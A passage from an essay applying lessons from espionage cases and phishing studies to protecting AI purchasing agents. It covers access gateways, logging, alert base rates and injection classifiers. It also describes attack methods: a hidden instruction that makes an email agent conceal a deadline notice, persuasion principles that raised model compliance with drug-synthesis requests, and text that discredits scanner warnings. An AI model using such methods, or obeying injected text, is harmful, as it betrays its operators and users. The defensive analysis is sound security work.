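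ACS kept logs, and many of Hanssen's searches would have been hard to explain, including those for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. But nobody reviewed the logs unless someone had already made an allegation. In spring 1999 he came across the FBI's hunt for a Russian mole, who was Hanssen himself, and within a day he had the name of the CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected. The FBI had meant to keep that case out of ACS, but staff uploaded many of the documents because of poor training or error.

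Strict enforcement of need-to-know would have prevented some of the damage, though probably not the worst of it. While still on a criminal squad in New York, Hanssen spent hours in the closed file room reading Soviet espionage files unrelated to his work, and he identified some of the FBI's most important sources. Most of what he sold after 1999 came from the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS). Strict enforcement should have kept him from seeing the material in either place. But in 1985, within two months of volunteering to the KGB, he named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, KGB officers who secretly worked for the FBI. He had just served in the Soviet Analytical Unit, where the job itself gave him access to the most sensitive Soviet sources. The Soviets executed both men. Aldrich Ames of the CIA had already named them that June, so they might have died without Hanssen's help.

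Need-to-know likewise can't keep the maximum price for motors from the instance that buys them.

Narrow access also shortens the list of suspects. When the FBI learned in late 1986 that Moscow had arrested Motorin and Martynov, it formed a task force to find out how the KGB had identified them. The inspector general found that the task force could not establish who in the FBI had access to the two cases, because document controls were poor and staff had ignored need-to-know. The task force therefore investigated none of those people, and Hanssen remained free for another 14 years. An operator whose gateway records which instance opened which file would have a list of suspects immediately.

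The Webster Commission recommended an independent security office and immediate training in the restrictions. The inspector general made 21 recommendations, including real-time alerts when someone opens a sensitive case without authority, audits to catch employees checking whether they are under investigation, and measures to stop staff from overriding restrictions. In August 2003, every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could still open every case in the division. The FBI declined to repair ACS because a replacement was due that December, but it abandoned the replacement in 2005. According to GCN (2007), the inspector general's follow-up review found that system security had improved but some fixes were still incomplete.

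### The office that kept its files back

The Webster Commission's account also contains a rare comparison between an office that compartmented its secrets and one that mostly didn't. In 1995 the FBI asked its New York office to assess ACS before deployment. The office gave an MIT intern an ordinary account, and the intern opened a number of restricted files in one afternoon. New York then generally refused to upload certain national-security information, in defiance of FBI policy. The Washington field office sometimes held files back too, but uploaded more.

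After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI's Russian intelligence units in Washington found that he had compromised many of their sources. The New York office had only two sources in jeopardy. In both cases, other offices had uploaded information from paper documents New York had sent them.

This is good evidence that withholding the files protected people, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The commission does not say how many sources each office had, and Hanssen was working in Washington and knew that office's programs well enough to search for them. The comparison also covers only what he took from ACS, not what he had learned in earlier jobs.

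The FBI meant ACS to hold its institutional memory, but New York's caution left agents elsewhere unable to search for information that the office had never entered. Counterespionage investigators stopped using the system to ask other offices for help. Some units distrusted the official compartments and built private databases, which the security staff did not supervise.

### The September 11 attacks and the case for sharing

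The best-known criticism of need-to-know comes from the 9/11 Commission's final report of 2004. The report describes how the government handled information about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. It later learned that his companion, Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on a watchlist until August 2001. When an FBI criminal investigator asked to join the search for Mihdhar that month, colleagues refused, citing rules that separated intelligence from criminal cases. The commission found that they had misunderstood those rules.

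The commission argued that need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Need-to-know also assumes the risk of disclosure outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. The commission regarded both as Cold War assumptions and wanted a culture of need-to-share instead.

The commission's proposal was more restrictive than that phrase suggests. Agencies would first write each report in its most shareable form, leaving out sources and methods. Anyone who needed more could ask for it, and the network would grant or refuse the request under set rules and record it. The commission wanted to control access to data rather than to the whole network, roughly as a gateway does for an AI agent.

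NBR's *Intelligence in the age of terror*, a review of a history of the CIA, gives the popular account that the agencies failed to predict the attacks mainly because the CIA had not told the FBI about the two hijackers. The commission was more cautious, counting this among several missed opportunities without concluding that taking any one of them would have stopped the attacks. Part of the failure was poor follow-up, which a looser access rule would not have fixed.

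The harm from too much separation is even harder to estimate than the benefit. A source's death is usually recorded, but when nobody connects two related facts, the failure usually leaves no trace unless a disaster prompts somebody to look for it.

In October 2001, before the Webster Commission reported, FBI managers decided that restrictions in ACS had hampered the investigation of the attacks. They removed the automatic restrictions on 19 categories of case, including international terrorism, and most restrictions that agents had set by hand also disappeared. Agents had less than a day to ask for exceptions. Information from foreign-intelligence wiretaps, which criminal investigators may use only under strict conditions, became visible across the FBI. The commission thought the change might be defensible but objected that managers had made it essentially without consulting the security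 staff. It also doubted that they could undo it, because the files had already been open for some time and ACS had no separate category for cases containing wiretap information.

### Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden

Wider sharing gave individual employees access to far more than their jobs required. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst who worked near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010, mainly on local militias. Need-to-know still applied on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's secret-level network, but it depended largely on users' restraint. The State Department had connected a database of diplomatic cables to the network for other agencies to use, so an analyst in Iraq could open reports from embassies around the world. Manning copied more than 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of battlefield reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them.

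People disagree about how much harm the release did. The cables named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence, but the general who led the Pentagon's review testified in 2013 that no deaths found in the review could be attributed to the release.

The State Department disconnected the cable database from SIPRNet in 2010, which ended the sharing along with the exposure. The Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on most of the network's computers. In October 2011, Executive Order 13587 created a task force on insider threats and required agencies to set up programs to detect them. A cap on how many cables each user could retrieve would have been a milder remedy than disconnection. No analyst needs a quarter of a million cables, even if it is hard to say which ones an analyst in Baghdad might need.

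Edward Snowden was a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii and had worked there as a system administrator. The NSA divided its secrets among compartments, but administrators maintained the computers that held them. Officials later said that Snowden's duties had included moving sensitive documents to safer locations, which gave him a reason to copy them. In 2013 he gave journalists documents about the NSA's surveillance programs. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed 1.5 million documents, a figure his supporters dispute.

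The NSA responded with a two-person rule for certain administrative work, and its director planned to automate the work of about 90 percent of its system administrators. A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

No foreign service recruited Manning or Snowden, so limiting outside approaches would have been little use. Herbig lists both under leaks rather than classic espionage, in which a foreign government receives the information. Classic espionage fell from 95 percent of the cases that began in the 1980s to 78 percent of those that began after 1990, partly because the authorities increasingly treat leaks and other related offenses as espionage.

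Software that manages AI agents often has an administrator's privileges. The manufacturer might divide its 100 prices among ten instances and then deploy an eleventh to maintain the file server. That instance could open every price file, so any supplier's email that reached it would put all 100 prices at risk.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence wing on Cape Cod. The job required a top secret clearance because the systems carried top secret material, but it did not require him to read that material. The FBI arrested him in April 2023 for posting classified documents, including intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat platform Discord. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

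The Air Force inspector general concluded that members of his unit knew he was looking at intelligence and failed to act properly on what they knew (Stars and Stripes, 2023). There was no evidence that his supervisors knew about the disclosures. They had seen him taking notes on intelligence and had told him to stop his "deep dives" into it, but he kept his access. Some who knew more did not tell security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought that a report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by months. The unit had also blurred the need-to-know rule by encouraging support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered.

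MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported disciplinary action against 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. The Air Force removed the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. A separate Pentagon review in July 2023 recommended assigning officers to control top secret documents, adding ways to detect electronic devices in secure rooms, and creating a joint office to oversee insider-threat monitoring.

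Hanssen's colleagues had been just as reluctant to report their concerns formally. In the late 1980s they realized they couldn't trust him with sensitive information and quietly tried to keep it from him, but nobody documented the breach that had alarmed them. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, and the supervisor did nothing. In both cases the software allowed the access, so enforcing need-to-know depended on people being willing to report a colleague.

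### The CIA's sources in China and Iran

The CIA had kept its informants in China and Iran apart from one another, yet it lost many of them at about the same time.

The losses in China began in late 2010 and continued for about two years. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), summarizing the New York Times's first account, reported that as many as 20 people were killed or imprisoned. Former officials said in Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) that China had executed around 30 people, including some who were close to the CIA's sources but were not sources themselves.

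According to these officials, the CIA used two covert communication systems in China. New sources, who might turn out to be double agents, received an interim system, while trusted sources used the main one. Users of the main system should have remained safe even if China captured the interim one. But the two shared some code, and a technical error connected them. When the agency suspected a breach, the FBI and the NSA tested the interim system and found that an expert with access to it could get into the main one. One former official also described links from the interim system to parts of the CIA's own website, which would have let Chinese investigators identify the system as the CIA's.

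The gap may have been open for only a few months. The CIA had brought the system from war zones in the Middle East, where it faced much less capable internet surveillance than in China. Once Chinese officers identified one source, they could follow that person to meetings with CIA officers and look for other sources.

In Iran, the CIA appeared to separate its spies even more strictly. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022) reported for Reuters that Gholamreza Hosseini, an engineer, offered the agency information about an Iranian nuclear site in 2007. The agency gave him a soccer news site, Iraniangoals.com, where typing a password into the search box opened a hidden message window. Former CIA officers said that each such site served only one spy, so that one arrest would not expose the others.

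But the CIA had mass-produced the sites. Any visitor could see the word "password" in the code behind the search box. The agency had often bought hosting in bulk, so many sites had consecutive IP addresses. It had even named another informant's site Iraniangoalkicks.com. Someone who discovered one site could therefore find others and watch who visited them. Iranian officers seized Hosseini at Tehran's airport in late 2010, and he spent nearly a decade in prison.

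Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022) describes how a University of Toronto team later identified 885 of the sites, in at least 29 languages, starting from a single site and using only public records. The team thought a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was online.

The cause of the Chinese losses remains in dispute. A joint CIA and FBI task force considered an informant, careless fieldwork and the communication system as possible causes, and blamed a combination of events. *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* (Goldman, 2018) covers the arrest of the suspected informant, former CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China defense information and received a 19-year sentence, but the plea did not settle whether he had exposed the network.

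Foreign Policy's sources thought he could not have done it alone, because the CIA compartmented its informants' identities so tightly that he would not have known them. They inferred this from how the rules should have worked, but Hanssen knew many things that the rules should have kept from him.

It is also unclear how China got into the interim system. The CIA might have given it to a double agent, Chinese officers might have seized a source's computer, perhaps with Lee's help, or they might have noticed unusual internet traffic. Some of the sources China identified were not active users of the system. Of the six former Iranian informants in the Reuters investigation, only Hosseini said he had used one of the websites. Another said the CIA had told him to leave information at a place in Turkey that it knew Iran was watching. Citizen Lab's work confirms that the sites were easy to find,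 but not that Iran caught any particular person that way. Nearly everything else about the failure comes from unnamed former officials, and the CIA has declined to comment.

The shared system is still the most likely explanation for how quickly the CIA lost sources. Careless meetings or an informant with limited knowledge should have exposed them a few at a time. Three former officers told Schectman and Sharafedin that the CIA gave its most valued sources custom-made tools, which suggests it recognized the risk of putting them on a shared system. If the agency disclosed how many of those sources it lost over the same years, we would know much better how well real separation works.

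### Why compartments that worked are hard to find

The New York office is one of very few published cases in which separation seems to have contained a known spy. Lee's case may be another. If he did not know the sources' identities, compartmentation limited what China could buy from him, and China had to break a communication system to get the rest.

Compartments have probably stopped spies in other cases too, but nobody holds an inquiry when a spy fails to get something. Nobody counts the recruitments that contact rules prevent, either. Even New York's success became known only because Hanssen had done so much damage in Washington. These inquiries are therefore good evidence of how compartments fail, but they provide almost no evidence of how often that happens.

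The FBI could have collected some of the missing data. Every silent hit in ACS recorded an employee's search for a case that the software would not show them. Most of these searches were probably innocent, but counting them, with some follow-up, would have shown how often the restrictions stopped someone who had no legitimate reason to look. An operator of AI agents can collect the same figures from its gateway, along with the email or web page that each instance read just before the refused request.

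### Access rules and shared systems for AI agents

Software can enforce need-to-know for an AI agent more strictly than an office can for its staff. Hanssen kept his access to the FBI's case files for six years while he worked at the State Department, in a job that took at most a few hours a day. He also visited former colleagues, walked into meetings uninvited and picked up secrets over lunch. A purchasing instance can't do any of this unless the operator makes it possible. When its order ends, the gateway can withdraw its access without anyone having to confront a colleague.

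But people still write the rules, and they can repeat the FBI's mistakes. An employee might save the maximum price in a restricted folder and again in an open one. A file called "motors, max $50, final" reveals the price to an instance that can list the folder but not open the file, much as the FBI's open summaries gave away restricted contents. If agents start with no access and are given only what each task needs, a forgotten setting will block some work but won't expose a secret. The 9/11 Commission's objection also applies, because whoever sets the permissions has to predict what a task will require. An instance that buys bearings might learn that a supplier is close to bankruptcy, and the instance ordering motors from the same supplier wouldn't know. Managers frustrated by these limits can also remove them quickly, as the FBI did in 2001.

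Shared infrastructure can defeat the separation between instances. The manufacturer may run a separate instance for each of six suppliers but give all six instances the same mail account, password or search index. A supplier that manipulates one instance could then use it to read the other suppliers' mail. The log of untrusted contacts is also shared and holds copies of text from every compartment, so no instance that reads suppliers' mail should be able to open it. Even with separate accounts and logs, the instances may run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

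The FBI and the NSA tested the CIA's interim system only after the CIA suspected that China had broken into it. An operator of AI agents can run a similar test before deployment by giving testers full control of one instance and counting how many of the other instances' secrets they can reach.

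## Do people report suspicious contacts, and could agents?

Contact reporting is meant to warn a security office early enough to prevent a betrayal, whereas need-to-know and compartmentation limit the damage from one. Reporting depends on people being willing to speak up, and they often keep quiet, as Teixeira's colleagues did.

### What cleared employees tell security offices

Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, studied why people with security clearances so rarely report one another. Defense Department rules had required supervisors to report worrying behavior since at least 1979, and coworkers since 1987. The researchers reviewed those rules, interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies, and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. The managers agreed that there were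 few reports of any kind. Self-reports were the most common, and they often arrived just before a periodic reinvestigation that might have uncovered the same facts. Reports by supervisors came next, and reports by coworkers were very rare.

These were impressions, because none of the agencies kept figures on its reports. But two earlier studies that Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize are consistent with them. One examined 864 cases from 1998 in which officials revoked a clearance. Supervisors had supplied 13 percent of the damaging information about military personnel and 4 or 5 percent of the damaging information about civilians and contractors. Coworkers had supplied about 1 percent at most. The other study sampled 4,721 reinvestigations, in which investigators question people directly. Coworkers provided relevant information in 1 to 3 percent of the cases where they were interviewed, compared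 with 16 to 29 percent for former spouses.

Most coworkers probably had nothing to report, so such low figures don't prove that they were hiding anything. To measure how often people fail to report, a researcher has to know what they saw. An anonymous 1992 survey of 13,432 government employees came closer by asking both what they had seen and whether they had reported it. Of the 281 who had seen somebody use an official position for personal benefit, 35 percent had reported it, compared with 78 percent of the 23 who had seen somebody accept a bribe or kickback.

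People in the focus groups similarly said they would report an obvious threat to security, but they hesitated to report drinking, debts and emotional problems, which they didn't connect with espionage. One manager said, "Big Brother is not the American way." Participants also found the rules vague and feared harming a colleague or suffering for speaking up.

Two scholars who reviewed the research literature for the study disagreed about how much reporting could be increased. Robert Giacalone thought that clearer rules and better training would raise it a little. Theodore Sarbin doubted that any rule could overcome what people learn from childhood, which is not to inform on their friends. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of serious behaviors that everyone must report, confidentiality for those who report them, and a database to track whether the changes worked.

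The problem seems to have lasted. In 2019 another PERSEREC study found that supervisors still didn't always recognize warning signs or pass them on. The experts interviewed for it again asked for clearer policy, and some thought people who failed to report faced too few consequences. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, interviewed staff at 16 financial organizations and found that they wanted to report coworkers who worried them, but not if doing so would hurt them.

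Two Navy cases from the 1980s show how much reporting depends on how colleagues interpret the evidence. Jonathan Pollard, an intelligence analyst, was spying for Israel. His supervisor had caught him lying and knew he requested so many top secret documents that the clerk struggled to log them. The supervisor considered him a poor employee and wanted him gone, but didn't suspect a security problem. Then a coworker reported seeing Pollard carry a package of top secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon and get into a car with his wife. The report led to his arrest.

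Jerry Whitworth belonged to John Walker's spy ring. His colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without authorization, saw classified papers in his locker and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported it before his arrest. They had at least as much evidence as Pollard's coworker did. A simple count of Pollard's document requests might have raised the alarm sooner, without anyone having to judge his character.

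### How Ames handled his contact reports

A contact report usually describes the reporter's own dealings, so it also depends on the reporter's honesty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes two sets of reports that Ames owed the CIA. One concerned Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat he met in Mexico City in 1982. CIA rules required him to report their romance, which some colleagues knew about, but he didn't report it until November 1983, after returning to Washington. In April 1984 he announced that he planned to marry her.

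That late report led the CIA to investigate Casas. It found nothing against her, but its counterintelligence staff still recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job, because his post gave him access to the agency's operations against Soviet intelligence officers around the world. The head of the operations directorate accepted the recommendation, but there is no record that anybody carried it out. Ames volunteered to spy for the KGB in April 1985.

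The other reports concerned Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet embassy official. The CIA had approved Ames's meetings with him because Ames was supposedly assessing him as a potential source. Chuvakhin became the go-between who took classified documents from Ames and brought him cash. Ames went on filing reports for a while, which gave the meetings an innocent explanation. CIA officials later testified that Ames had to make the operation look promising enough to continue, but not so promising that another officer would want to take it over.

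By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing formal reports, though he mentioned some of the meetings to a CIA field office. The FBI knew the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports. It assumed Ames was slow with his paperwork, as he had been for years, and neither agency pursued the matter. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

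Ames's false reports helped him, but his failure to report other meetings should have exposed him. The FBI knew about those meetings independently, and comparing its information with his reports would have revealed the omissions within weeks. Someone likewise has to check an agent's account of its contacts against an independent record.

### Phishing experiments

Nobody knows how many suspicious approaches employees with security clearances receive, so the share they report is unknown. Employers can measure this share for phishing (deceptive email meant to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files) by sending fake attacks to their own staff.

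Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake phishing emails over 15 months to 14,773 employees of a large company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. A button in the email program let employees report anything suspicious. Those who used computers for a wide range of work reported 22 percent of the fake emails they received, compared with 10 percent for those who seldom used computers and 8 percent for those who used only specialized software.

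So even the best group missed or ignored most of the emails, but not everyone on a large staff needs to report. About 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. From these rates, Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 employees received the same email, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. They found no sign that employees tired of reporting over the 15 months, and those who were thanked for a correct report or told it was correct later reported more.

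The warnings came mostly from people the emails hadn't fooled. Of those who did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, only 6 percent reported the email immediately. In *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, Burda, Allodi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 university employees who had reported phishing. They said they were more inclined to report well-made fakes, because these seemed the most dangerous. But the paper also cites evidence that people report such emails less often, presumably because they don't realize the emails are fake.

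Training seems to help very little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of a California hospital system. The system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and anyone in a training group who clicked on a fake phishing link saw a lesson. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 percent after the first month to 56 percent after the eighth, another example of risk accumulating over repeated contacts. Lain and colleagues found that employees who saw a training page after a mistake later made more mistakes than those who didn't see one.

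Ho and colleagues measured clicks, so their training might still have increased reporting. Phishing is also only a proxy for the contacts that worry intelligence services. Reporting a stranger's email takes one click and poses no risk to the employee, while reporting a lover, a paying client or a colleague can end a relationship or a career. A recruiter may also spend months on friendly conversation before asking for anything improper. But cleared staff, unlike most office workers, have a legal duty to report. The experiments therefore don't show what share of espionage approaches people report. They are a better guide for a purchasing agent, whose mail arrives from outsiders in separate messages that software can count.

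### Recording everything an agent reads

If the gateway logs untrusted sources, the agent can't leave out a contact the way Ames left out meetings, and it has no colleague to protect. Each entry should include a copy of the text and record which instance received it and which secrets that instance held, so that the log can be searched later.

This removes the reluctance but leaves a lot to read. Suppose the manufacturer's agents open a total of 10,000 supplier emails, attachments and web pages a day. At one minute each, reading them all would take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. Software therefore has to choose which items a person sees, and its mistakes matter more than one might expect.

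Suppose one item in 100,000 is hostile, so that one arrives about every ten days. A detector catches 95 percent of hostile items and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it produces about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.095 true alerts, so about one alert in 1,050 is real. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

| Hostile items | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
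|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 100 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 1.1 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 109 | 1 in 12 |

Catching every hostile message would hardly help, because nearly all of the alerts come from harmless mail. The detector would become usable if false alarms fell by a factor of 100, or if a much higher share of the mail were hostile.

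A second, slower check can also reduce the number of alerts a person has to review. If it dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and mistakenly dismissed 10 percent of the true alerts, a person would see about one alert a day, and one in 13 would be real, but the two checks together would miss about one attack in seven. The company in Lain and colleagues' study did something similar. Its employees reported 7,191 emails that weren't part of the experiment, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. An automatic filter sorted them and left 689 for administrators, about 1.5 a day. The administrators overruled the filter 50 times.

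People also become careless when they have to approve many requests in a row. According to a secondhand account on the website Hyrax, human reviewers in tests by Anthropic stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding agent, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, stopped 937 of the same commands. The tests used commands rather than suspicious emails, but someone searching 1,050 alerts for a real one would probably do no better than the reviewers.

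The response to an alert can be automatic. The gateway could pass a flagged email to an instance that doesn't know the maximum price, or hold that instance's replies until another check finishes. A false alarm would then cause a short delay, and the manufacturer could tolerate 100 of those a day. An automatic response is also fast enough to stop a manipulated agent, which can send a file in seconds. A report within five minutes is quick for an office but would be too slow here.

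### How well software detects hostile text

The rates in the table are assumptions. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured actual rates for a related task, in which AI email agents had to recognize ordinary phishing written to fool people. The test covered 11 models and 10 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. One older model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1 percent of phishing emails when its prompt stressed security and 97 percent when its prompt stressed efficiency. Written instructions evidently change a model's vigilance far more than training changed the hospital employees'.

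With its best prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected 93.7 percent of the phishing and raised false alarms on 3.8 percent of legitimate mail. At those rates, the manufacturer's 10,000 items would produce 380 alerts a day, and about one alert in 4,060 would be real.

Even these figures are probably too favorable. The best prompts relied heavily on whether the links in an email led to the sender's own domain. When the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender address and the links, the detection rate of these prompts fell by up to half. In the explanations that Litvak examined, the models had mostly followed their instructions correctly and judged the email legitimate because the domains matched. The rule also worked unusually well on the legitimate test mail, because 98.4 percent of it had matching domains. Real suppliers who link to file-sharing sites would set off more false alarms.

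Prompt injections are a different target because they are written for the model rather than a human reader. Anthropic scans for them separately in auto mode, a setting that lets Claude take most actions without asking for approval. A probe examines files, web pages and other material before the agent sees them. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A second classifier checks each action before it runs.

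Lain and colleagues found that a short warning of this kind above a suspicious email made employees less likely to fall for it, and that a more detailed warning was no better. But an agent receives the warning as more text in the same context as the attack. A hostile email could claim that the company's scanner often adds such warnings by mistake, so the check on actions is still necessary.

The classifier also reads hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. It should have no secrets or tools and return only a verdict. Ideally, it would be a different model from the agent, to guard against shared weaknesses. It also shouldn't read the agent's explanations of its actions, because a manipulated agent can produce persuasive ones.

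### Alerts from the agent itself

An agent could also raise alerts, and it has an advantage over a general filter because it knows the task. For example, a supplier might write that the purchasing manager has agreed to share budgets. The wording might not look malicious, but an agent with the manager's instructions in its context can see that they contain no such agreement.

But an agent that has already fallen for an attack can't be relied on to report it. An attacker who persuades it to reveal the maximum price can use the same text to keep it quiet, so a missing alert isn't evidence that nothing happened. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply concealed both the injection and the harmful action. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and an instruction hidden in a marketing message directed the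 agent to mark a notice about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeded, the summary looked normal to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in all, including some against every model.

The full history of an agent's actions would often reveal such an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider those histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They count successful attacks, so their results don't show how often an agent that resisted also warned its user. Operators need to know this because agents that resist could warn the others, as employees who weren't fooled warned the company in Lain and colleagues' study.

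Suppose a hostile message manipulates half of the instances that read it, and one in five of the others raises an alert. Each instance then has a 10 percent chance of raising an alert. If 30 instances read the message and their responses are independent, the chance of at least one alert is 96 percent, though the message will have manipulated about 15 of them. If the message exploits a shared weakness and works on every instance, none will raise an alert.

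The manufacturer could measure how often its own agents report suspicious messages, as companies do with staff, by mixing harmless test injections into ordinary mail and counting the alerts. The tests would have to vary, or they would measure only whether the agents recognize earlier examples.

Researchers are also looking for signs of an attack that don't depend on what the agent writes. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looks for them in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The attacker can plant text in something the agent will read, such as an email, but can't alter the agent's instructions or code. This kind of monitoring could catch an attack even when the agent has been told to stay silent. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a manufacturer that rents a model from a vendor usually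 doesn't have.

### Recalling every instance that met the same source

When somebody confirms that a message is hostile, searching the log reveals who else has read it. Lain and colleagues showed the value of such a search with email. In the last five months of their study, employees reported real phishing emails 918 times. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked those reports to 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 emails, or about 31 per report.

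An operator of AI agents can do more than an email administrator. Suppose 40 instances have opened a supplier's brochure before a check finds a hidden instruction in it. The gateway can pause those still running, hold their unsent messages and restart them with an empty context. For those that have finished, it can list what they sent and any files or persistent memory notes they wrote. Later instances may have read those files or notes, so the search has to cover those instances too.

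The search has to look for similar text and related senders, not just exact copies, because an attacker can change a few words in each message. It will therefore sometimes pause instances that read something harmless. This causes only modest disruption if it happens only after a confirmed attack.

Other companies may have received the same brochure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation create a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including blocked attempts and injections that the operator contained. One company's alert could then prompt another to search its logs. Counting near misses would also help estimate what share of the material agents read is hostile, a figure that was assumed in the base-rate calculation.

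A recall can stop an attack from spreading, but it can't undo a leak that has already happened. The operator can replace a leaked password within minutes, but the manufacturer would have more trouble changing its maximum price, since the motors are still worth $50 to it after a supplier learns the figure. An intelligence service can't change an informant's past once details of it have leaked.

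## Experiments on talking or tricking agents out of secrets

Some instances that read a hostile brochure may leak a secret before the operator recalls them. How often that happens depends on the attack's success rate per contact, which researchers have estimated for both persuasion in conversation and prompt injection.

### Persuasion in a single request

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on models. They used seven principles of influence from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the paper's authors. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, for help making one of six regulated substances. Each request had two versions of similar length and tone, only one of which used the principle.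 They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. On average, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted a smaller request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The requester belongs to the same family or group | 23% | 45% |
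| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The requester is a recognized expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The requester has done a favor | 24% | 31% |

The rates without persuasion range from 19 to 57 percent, a wider gap than any principle produced. The neutral requests differed only in wording and framing, so small changes in phrasing evidently have a large effect on the rates. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles.

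The average of 35.3 percent is also a poor guide to how often models comply in general. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes agreed and sometimes refused, so that persuasion had room to make a difference. The increase, which multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9, is more informative. If persuasion had the same effect on an attack that works once in 1,000 contacts, the operator would have to cut the contact limit roughly in half to keep the same risk. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect carries over to requests that models almost always refuse.

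It is also unclear how well the result applies to secrets. The persuader here was the model's user, whom it is supposed to help, while a supplier is an outsider whose wishes should carry less weight. On the other hand, developers train models specifically to refuse requests about drugs, whereas the number 50 looks harmless and is secret only because of the purchasing manager's instructions.

In an earlier study of 28,000 conversations, the same team raised the compliance of an older model, GPT-4o mini, from 33.4 to 72.1 percent. The smaller effect on the newer models may reflect progress, and their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But the request in the earlier study, to insult the user, was also easier.

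### Simulated scams

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play scammers and victims against one another in 18,648 dialogues of up to 10 turns, in English and Chinese. The scams followed ten types of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security. Two people checked every outcome.

The scammer reached its goal in 4.1 to 5.4 percent of dialogues, depending on the language. The victim recognized the scam in about a third of them. Another 30 to 41 percent ended without a clear result, and the rest broke down, mostly because a model's safety rules interrupted the role-play.

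The unresolved dialogues averaged more than nine turns, so most of them probably ended because they reached the 10-turn limit. With more turns, some of those victims might have given in, and others might have caught on. If the scam had eventually worked in one in eight of these dialogues, the overall success rate would have roughly doubled. The experiment shows only that most of these scams had not worked within 10 turns, not that long conversations are safe.

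Yuan and colleagues caution that their figures don't estimate how well scams would work in practice. They left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play the scammer. The victims were also playing ordinary people with nothing real to lose, and placeholders replaced all account numbers and codes.

### Agents that can make payments

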